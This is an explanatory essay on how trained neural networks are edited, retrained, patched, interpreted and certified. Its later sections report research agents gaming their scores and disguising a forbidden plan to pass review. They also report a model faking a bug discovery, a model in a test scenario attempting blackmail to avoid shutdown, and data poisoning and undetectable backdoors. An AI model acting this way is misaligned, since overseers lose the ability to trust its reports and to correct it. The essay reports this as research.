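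In the two-unit network, the units give 4 and 0 at (1, 3), so an edit that must preserve this answer can't change the first output weight but can freely change the second. At (5, 1) they give 6 and 4. If the edit must preserve that answer too, it can't change either weight, and the answer at (3, 1) stays wrong. A large matrix leaves more room for edits, but the answers are guaranteed to stay the same only for the keys that someone included.

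AlphaEdit's results also depend heavily on the model. Ren and colleagues found that it collapsed under sequential edits on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, whatever settings they tried.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to repeatedly adding changes to the same matrix, which makes its numbers grow and makes it amplify some directions far more than others. The paper's method, MOSE, instead multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects it and leaves both properties unchanged. The paper reports 12.08 percent better performance over sequential edits than existing methods, with 95.73 percent of the models' general abilities intact. A numerically stable matrix can still give wrong answers, so MOSE relies on a separate penalty to protect other facts from changes.

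Huang and colleagues plan the changes to a fact and its related facts together, and check the plan before they change the weights. If the planned values would fail to produce the intended answers, their system does not make the edit, which sensibly avoids a risky repair but leaves the fault in place. They report gains of at least 7 percent on measures of ripple effects.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports the most impressive results over thousands of edits. Its method fine-tunes a single matrix. It stops raising the probability of a new answer once that probability reaches 85 percent, and it is designed to keep the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on a standard set of question-and-answer facts, reliability was 99.9 percent, and 86.5 percent of the predictions on unrelated prompts were unchanged. The average score on five general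 tests, including mathematics and translation, fell only from 62.1 to 61.4, compared with a fall to 35.3 with AlphaEdit.

On a harder set of deliberately false facts, KLOD still had a reliability of 99.7 percent but preserved only 44.8 percent of the unrelated predictions. The two closest rival methods preserved less than 2 percent. The reliability figures are probably too high, because this test fed the model the correct answers piece by piece, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge.

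KLOD also processes all 3,000 edits together, in shuffled batches over several passes, so it is closer to a short, tightly restricted training run than to a series of separate repairs. Its results are little evidence of what would happen if the corrections arrived one by one over a year.

These experiments all concern separate facts or events, and ROME and its successors need a subject's name to supply the key. The wrong allowance in the tax network, however, affects every married couple with foreign income, and no name on their tax returns leads to a single entry that an engineer could rewrite. She therefore has to retrain the network, which is the usual repair.

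## How are trained networks maintained in practice?

Editing a network's weights directly tends to spoil its other answers, so engineers repeatedly collect cases it got wrong, add or correct training examples, retrain or fine-tune it, and test the new version on chosen inputs. They release the new version to a few users first, monitor it, and return to the old one if it does badly. When retraining would take too long, they put ordinary code around the network to catch its known mistakes.

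People can keep a network in service for a long time this way. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes one that several Swedish banks had used for more than ten years to value real estate. But retraining can change any of a network's answers, so every repair may introduce new faults.

### The retraining loop

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 18 engineers who maintain machine-learning models in areas such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. Eighteen interviews can show which practices exist but not how common they are.

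At one company, every wrong prediction goes into a queue. Three people work through it once a week, and analysts then collect more data like the failed cases. These examples also go into the test set, which engineers use to check later versions. Ten of the 18 mentioned a central queue of bugs, which often held more bugs than the team could handle in time. One of them looked into bugs only when many customers were getting the same kind of mistake, so an error in a single couple's tax allowance might go unfixed for a long time.

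Teams may also learn late that an answer was wrong. One engineer said feedback always took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Another company paid freelancers to label about 20 new examples every day. People who label the same example often disagree, so a third company kept its own experts to check the labelling it had outsourced.

Many companies retrain on a schedule, even when nobody has reported a fault, because the world changes and old training data describes it less well. The intervals ranged from hours to months, and none of the engineers had a scientific method for choosing them. One described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another engineer's company, where training took three or four hours, started each run when the last one finished.

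Companies release a new version in stages, even after it passes its tests. One large company runs it on test machines, then on two further groups of machines, and then everywhere. A person reviews the results before each step, even where retraining is automatic. A company with a customer-service chatbot also lets staff pose as customers and insult it, to see whether it swears back. The whole process can take several months, and by then users' habits may have changed so much that the improvement no longer makes sense.

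After the release, engineers take turns on call, usually for a week or two, and respond to automatic alerts. One engineer guessed that 90 percent of the alerts needed no immediate action. New staff at another company shadow a colleague until they can tell which alerts matter. If a model fails badly, several of the companies can switch to an older or simpler one they keep ready.

The loop itself runs on ordinary code, and sometimes only reading that code reveals a fault. One engineer recalled that someone had swapped two variables while changing a training program. The retrained model's accuracy was high, so the tests did not catch the mistake. A reviewer happened to notice it in the code, and the engineer could think of no other way the team would have found it.

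### Patches around the network

One of the companies had a model that picks out names in text, and it kept getting the Egyptian president's name wrong because people spell it in so many ways. To retrain the model properly, the team would have had to relabel all the training data. Instead, an engineer corrected the model (Software 2.0) with a hand-written rule (Software 1.0) that recognises any string of letters close enough to the name.

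Another company's language model suggests replies to customers. If a customer asks when a shop opens, the model may suggest "9 am" with no information about the shop, so the engineers added a filter that blocks every suggestion containing a time. The filter presumably blocks some correct times too, but the engineers found filters more effective than trying to retrain the model to produce correct replies.

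Cesarano and Monperrus call such filters guardrails, and point out that a product with guardrails can behave very differently from the same model tested alone. Engineers can also change the model's input by rewriting its prompt or retrieving documents for it to use. In the editing experiments, retrieval did better than changing the weights.

Each patch is easy to read, but a large collection of them is hard to maintain. Most of the systems that the engineers described to Shankar and colleagues had become "pipeline jungles" of models, rules and filters. One engineer said it was too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because something else might fail. That caution is reasonable. Anyone can read what a filter blocks, but deciding whether the product still needs it requires knowing what the current model does without it, and tests can show that only for the inputs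 they include.

Some companies train a separate model for each customer, so that a fault in one model affects only that customer, but this leaves them with more models to maintain. In *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning*, a review of 124 papers, Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini (2025) warn that a growing company of this kind can end up managing thousands of models.

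### Why every update is a risk

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned that teams that build machine-learning systems quickly often face massive maintenance costs later. The paper is still a standard reference. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the foundation of a field in which researchers now distinguish 31 types of such "technical debt".

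Its best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Sculley and colleagues point out that adding, removing or altering one input can change how the model uses all the others, because training fits all the weights together.

A made-up model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose that a bank estimates the value of a home, in thousands, as

value = 2 × floor area + 20 × number of rooms

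Most homes in the training data have about one room for every 20 square metres. The bank decides that its room counts are unreliable, drops them and retrains the model. The weight on rooms was 20, so for most homes the rooms added about as much to the value as a weight of 1 on floor area would. Retraining can therefore compensate by raising the weight on floor area from 2 to about 3. Ordinary homes keep roughly the same value, but the value of a 100-square-metre loft with a single room rises from 220 to about 300, although nobody meant to change how the model treats floor area. In a large network, the bank would have to find the loft by testing.

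An improvement in the overall score can hide many such changes. Suppose that retraining raises a network's accuracy on 10,000 test cases from 90 to 92 percent, with these results:

| | Right after update | Wrong after update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before update | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Wrong before update | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new version repairs 600 answers and breaks 400. Half of the 800 remaining errors are therefore regressions, which affect people for whom the program used to work. The two accuracy figures show only the net gain of 200 correct answers. From those figures alone, the number of broken answers could be anything from 0 to 800, so engineers have to compare the versions case by case.

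A small test can miss the improvement. In a random sample of 500 of these cases, the update would on average fix about 30 answers and break about 20. But in about 9 percent of such samples, the new version would by chance do no better than the old one.

The 400 broken answers may also mostly affect one kind of customer. The interviewed engineers therefore test groups of cases separately, but they have to think of the groups first, and they discover some only after release. Shivashankar and colleagues add that improving one component can make a whole system less accurate, presumably because other components have adapted to its errors. The team may then be unable to improve the system by improving one component alone.

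Companies that rent a model over the internet can get updates they didn't ask for. Cesarano and Monperrus cite tests by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which the accuracy of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent within three months.

The drop in scores alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 lost the ability to check if a number is prime. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always answers "not prime" scores 50 percent, regardless of its ability. An update might change only a habit, such as whether the model works through a problem before answering. Either change is a problem for a customer whose product depended on the old answers, but a better prompt may be enough to restore a habit, whereas a model that has lost the ability needs more training.

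### Finding the cause and going back

When a system with many parts starts to give worse answers, engineers may be unable to tell which change caused the problem. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. Within two weeks, the team re-indexes the documents, tightens a guardrail and edits the prompt. The answers get worse, but nothing crashes and the system responds at its usual speed. The team could trace the fault if each answer came with a record of the exact versions used to produce it, but the usual tools don't keep one. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the observability gap, one of four ways AI systems lack protections that ordinary software has.

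The versioning gap makes it hard to return to an earlier version of an AI system. Engineers can easily restore an old model if they have kept the file, but the parts around it have to match. A document index works only with the model that converted the documents into numbers, and a prompt may rely on the exact format of another model's answers. Ordinary software has lockfiles, which list the exact version of every component, and Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent for AI systems. Such a list would not help customers who rent a model if the provider no longer offers the old version.

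Because two identical training runs produce different weights, an outsider also can't repeat the training to confirm that a network came from the process its maker describes. An attacker who tampered with the training could supply altered weights along with valid records. Repeating an experiment even approximately takes careful record-keeping. Arpteg and colleagues say a team may need to record the hardware, the installed software, the training code, the settings, the data and the version of the model. The data is among the hardest of these to track, and storing every version can be very expensive.

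The last gap is traceability, which means knowing which data went into which models. It became a practical problem in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. Developers had already used the collection to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and many other models. The report recommended that developers retire those models and stop distributing them where feasible. However, nobody had a complete list of them, and no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it.

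### Is the dataset readable source code?

If the dataset is the source code, as Karpathy suggested, it needs the same checks as other source code. Arpteg and colleagues argue that people should test data as thoroughly as code, though in 2018 they found no established way to do so.

The comparison works fairly well for small, orderly datasets. An engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed noticed that a dataset covered only 40 of the 50 states it should have. Every record could have been correct, so reading them one by one might not have revealed the fault, but counting the states did.

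Checking the training data by hand works much less well for LAION-5B. At one second per image, a person would need about 158 years without a break to look through the collection, and the illegal images that Stanford found made up about one in five million. Deleting them also does less than deleting a bad line of code. After a programmer removes the line and recompiles the program, the new binary won't contain it. An image deleted from a dataset may still have influenced every network already trained on that dataset, and those networks stay the same until someone retrains them from a point before they used the image.

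A small part of a dataset can have a large effect. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an experiment in which researchers altered 0.01 percent of the training data for one kind of image model and so installed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. They also cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with datasets collected from the web for as little as 60 dollars. If one example in 10,000 is altered, an inspector who reads 1,000 at random has a 90 percent chance of seeing none of the altered ones.

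Even someone who found a strange training example could not tell from reading it what the network would learn, because that also depends on all the other examples and on the training procedure.

### AI agents that repair models

The loop depends more on tests than on reading, so software can run much of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes language models with little human help to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

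A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise their own repairs for ten unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Both projects came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the second used Anthropic's Claude models as its agents.

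The agents repaired small language models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, wrote a program to carry it out, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the new weights to a separate program for testing. They shared their results and could build on one another's code. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or on answers from a stronger model.

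Three to five tests measured each behaviour. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the repair had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75 percent of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root matching the number of tests. If a method closed 75 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 50 percent, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not win by improving results on some tests and neglecting another.

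The repairs also had to leave the model's other abilities largely intact, so the researchers rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check compares overall scores, so it could miss regressions like the 400 in the table when other answers improve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the paper claims only that the fixes largely preserved them.

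For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all cases to simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. These results are stronger than a high score on the tests the agents were working on. When the agents worked on only one test, their repairs did not carry over to others.

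The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents were still far cheaper, at about 4 dollars an hour compared with 150 for a researcher.

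The researchers also tried a repair on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual training against such behaviour. Sonnet could only create training data, and the researchers rejected any attempt that clearly worsened one of the ten behaviours or made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best attempt scored 65 percent in the simulated conversations, while the released model scored 72 percent. That attempt used only about 2,400 training examples, which a person could read in 20 hours at half a minute each. The score covers only these ten behaviours, so it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the usual training.

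A monitoring system and a further review by Claude found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), though they may have missed other cases. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none of the repairs they reported came from them.

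The study has a bolder title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. That title omits the paper's qualifier "well-characterized", which matters because the agents can repair only what somebody already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated AI safety research may produce convincing results whose serious errors neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers overconfident. Chen and colleagues reply that tests chosen in advance, not human judgement, decided whether their repairs worked. That is a good answer for the ten behaviours in the experiment, but not for faults that nobody has written a test for.

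Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, so people can read what it did even though the network itself is unreadable. But the agents wrote 1,601 of these papers, and the systems that compared them with the code and searched for cheating were also AI models.

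## How much can interpretability research let people inspect?

Interpretability researchers try to use a network's weights and internal activity to explain what it computes. If they succeeded completely, engineers could maintain a network much as they maintain code, by finding the cause of a fault and predicting what a repair would affect. So far, researchers can often find part of the cause of a single answer, and in small networks trained for the purpose, they have predicted new faults by reading the network.

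### Splitting activity into features

If networks do represent features as overlapping directions, the activity of a single unit says little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes the activity x in one layer, turns it into strengths f for a much longer list of features, and rebuilds the activity from them:

f = relu(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d

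Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has a fixed length. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In the small network with five features in a plane, suppose the activity is feature 1 at strength 1. Feature 1 alone describes it exactly, but so do its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each, because their sideways parts cancel. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the single feature. The penalty also makes the description slightly wrong. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 0.95, which leaves out a twentieth of the activity.

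People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have an AI model suggest a name. These names let an engineer describe what was active when a fault occurred. The engineer also needs to know how the features act on one another, and these interactions are much harder to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that connected such features into circuits, the parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. Those circuits had thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

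### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make it with a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. Its training objective has the same two parts, but it learns to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward modules, so it can stand in for them. For a given text, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

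A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the connection between them. If "Texas" has strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see which ones mattered.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the graph by changing these features in the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made it output other state capitals, and replacing the "Texas" features with "California"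 ones made it output "Sacramento".

This helps people find the cause of an error. If the model had answered "Houston", a graph might show whether it had picked the wrong state or had failed to look for a capital. Those faults would need different training examples.

But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for texts of a few dozen words. A team with a thousand wrong answers to investigate would have time to trace only a few of them. Outsiders can also make such graphs for some models with public weights, using the software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

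The graphs also describe a stand-in for the model. In a smaller research model, the best stand-in built from transcoder features produced the same next word or word fragment as the original in only 50 percent of test cases, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones. For each graph they therefore add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the output match exactly. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

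For maintenance, the bigger limitation is that each graph covers a single text. The researchers also tried to read the connections that hold across all texts, but overlapping features made these harder to interpret, and the paper's successful example is adding small numbers. An engineer who weakened the "Texas" features to correct one answer would still have to run the model on other questions about Texas to see whether she had broken other answers.

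### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of translating its activity. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept over many units.

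The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it while every other unit was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the network relied on that circuit.

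One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections, and following it is close to reading code. One unit is active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

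A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the cut-off is 0.15. After ten symbols, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But after 40 symbols the nested list averages only 0.05, so the circuit wrongly closes it with one bracket.

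The actual numbers differ, but the researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then produced it in the full model. They also made the model fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. A programmer who saw code take an average where it needed a count would expect both bugs. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability, which suggests that those networks use a related method.

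This is the best evidence so far that people can predict a network's faults by inspecting it. Predicting the side effects of a repair is harder. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an engineer who changed them would have 32 others to check, which is manageable. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task to narrow the search.

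The researchers interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers conclude that their method can't produce a readable model that competes with the best ones.

Later work examined such networks one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have explanations of their own, which is not true of ordinary networks. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially explained, so the explained share of all weights looks more impressive than the explained share of nonzero weights.

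Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a learned translation between their internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

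### Reading a model's unspoken words

A newer method gives up on a complete description and is much cheaper to use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in a layer into words that the model may produce later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity h would change the activity in the final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The lens is then

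lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A reader sees a ranked list of words. After the initial measurement, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.

The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory in neuroscience, and the paper compares these words to the thoughts that people can report. Engineers can use the lens without accepting the comparison.

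In one test, the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's code. It failed, so it inserted a bug and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" where it wrote that it would add something, before its text mentioned deception. An engineer could use such readings to choose which transcripts to examine.

The lens can also show that a model passed a test for the wrong reason. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never did in 180 runs. In those runs, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the activity behind such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good behaviour in the original test therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was artificial. This is a serious problem for teams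 that judge repairs by behavioural testing, because users' requests may not look like tests.

Another experiment examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks and then only partly corrected with safety training. The model behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved on programming tasks that took several steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and made each answer begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed terms such as "secretly" and "fraud" far more often than it did in a model without the bad training. Safety training had reduced the signal but not removed it. The researchers already knew what was wrong with the model and counted words from a list about deception, so finding an unknown fault would be harder.

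They then used the theory behind the lens to design a repair. If a model's silent reasoning uses words it might say later, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it about the situation. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through up to 10,000 tasks, asked it questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it only on answers that reflected Anthropic's written principles. In a test on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nobody asked the model to reflect.

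After this training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly". When the researchers suppressed the activity behind 176 such words, the dishonesty score rose again to 0.22. Suppressing it in the untrained model changed nothing. On a second test, with 100 role-playing scenarios, the training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing that activity raised it only to 0.23. So inspection helped suggest a repair and then explained most of its effect in one test and part of it in the other. The repair was still a round of training, and two tests of honesty can't show what else it changed.

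The lens also describes only a small part of the model's activity, never more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer. That part matters more than its size suggests. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Changing the part the lens describes brought a different item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while changing the rest did so in 5 percent.

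But when the researchers completely suppressed the small part, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was favourable. The lens might therefore never show a fault in such a routine task. The researchers also cannot make sense of some readings, and a concept without a one-word name may not show up clearly. The lens could not help with the tax network, which produces an amount of money and has no vocabulary to translate its activity into.

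### Complete explanations or useful parts

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to work out how models compute their answers, and Gao and colleagues want to do so completely. They propose building readable models with abilities up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If ordinary networks of all sizes reuse the same kinds of circuit, people could learn to recognise those circuits in small models and then look for them in large ones. The shared failure on long lists is a small piece of evidence for such reuse.

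They acknowledge that the plan could fail, because more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and even a correct explanation could be too large for a person to follow. So they also suggest the narrower aim of training a readable counterpart of an advanced model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

For the models that companies now sell, the evidence favours the narrower aim of building partial tools. The complete explanations cover only small choices, such as whether to write one bracket or two, while partial tools have found problems in commercial models that were not apparent from the models' own text. But partial tools can't replace inspection when engineers maintain a model. If an engineer retrains a model to be more honest, a tool for detecting deception may show whether the repair worked, but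 it won't show whether the model has become worse at translating contracts. To predict that by reading the network, she would need to understand the parts that translate and how they overlap with the parts she changed.

Anthropic and Gao et al. both suggest that AI may have to help interpret larger circuits. That could remove the limit set by how many hours people can spend, but engineers would then rely on an explanation that another model wrote and would still need a way to check it.

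### Faults that inspection can't find

Better tools may never find some deliberately planted faults. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application. They call a backdoor undetectable if, without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

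The paper first considers a bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers. It proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. The bank could not efficiently find even one application on which the altered network and the original disagree, so behavioural testing would not reveal the backdoor.

The stronger result holds even if the bank can also examine every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two specific training methods. For random Fourier features, they assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For training networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, they assume that a certain faint pattern in random-looking data is hard to find. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but they are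 standard in cryptography and related theory.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result for someone who can read the weights is narrower and doesn't cover the many-layered networks behind today's language models. They leave other popular training methods as an open question.

The theorem also doesn't show how often anyone plants such backdoors, or that accidental faults are hard to find. Such a backdoor stays hidden because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur by chance, but the wrong tax allowance appears whenever a married couple with foreign income files a return.

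Retraining may not remove a planted backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive further training. A bank could add random noise to each application to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. It could also demand proof that the company had honestly carried out an agreed training procedure. This would give the company considerably more work, and would be much harder to arrange if the bank were also paying for the expertise to design the procedure.

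## On what terms do safety-critical industries accept opaque components?

No inspector can check a trained network by reading it, so regulators in aviation, medicine and banking mostly ask for other kinds of evidence. They may also restrict what a network does and how its maker changes it. Aviation needed to change a lot to accept networks, because its software rules assume that engineers can give a reason for every line of code.

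### Tracing every line to a requirement

US and European authorities accept a standard called DO-178C for the software on aircraft. Engineers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and each part of it, and link those requirements to the code. An inspector can pick a line of code and follow the links back through the requirements to see why it is there. The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could cause, on a scale from level A, for catastrophic failures, to level E, for failures that don't affect safety.

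The rule about married couples can be traced to two particular lines in the tax program, but in the tax network it leads to about 1.1 million weights, none of which exists because of that rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the same problem. Training breaks the links between requirements and weights, because the designer can't derive requirements that describe the weights or show that the weights cover the higher-level requirements.

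The usual check on testing, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, also fails for neural networks. If every test of the tax program uses a taxpayer who is single, the line that sets the couples' allowance never runs, and the measurement shows that it is untested. But a network uses practically all its units on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage, which makes the figure worthless.

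### A collision-avoidance table that was too big

Researchers tried a different kind of evidence on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes seven facts about an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. It then advises that the aircraft is clear of conflict or should make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

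An optimisation procedure, not a programmer, produced these decisions by scoring each of the five pieces of advice in millions of situations and storing the scores in a table. Even after engineers thinned it out, the table held 600 million scores for 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older aircraft computers can't hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

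Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the table. The network took up 2.4 megabytes and gave different advice from the table in 2 percent of situations, but it needed 50 times as long to compute an answer. The researchers therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at about the same height.

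In simulations, the first set of small networks led to 1,846 near collisions per 10 million encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table. One problem was a penalty in the table that discourages the system from announcing "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass too close. The penalty starts abruptly, and networks are bad at reproducing abrupt jumps. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code apply it to the networks' output, much like the hand-written rules that companies put around their models.

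After this change and another to the training, the figure fell to 1,451, compared with 1,472 for the table. That difference is probably too small to be meaningful. The new networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often than the table did, but they performed about as well overall and took up a thousandth of the space.

### Proving facts about a network nobody can read

Ten million simulations can't cover every encounter, because distances and angles vary continuously. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can prove a statement about all the inputs in a given range, even if no one understands the network.

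The network with two units that an engineer tried to repair by hand is small enough to show how:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 4, and that the output must never exceed 8. To prove this, we look for an input that breaks the rule and show that there isn't one. The first unit's input can't be negative, so relu leaves it unchanged. The second unit has two cases:

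- If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 8.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, the second unit gives zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is less than 8.

So checking two cases proves the rule for infinitely many inputs. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues examined had 300 units, which could mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one.

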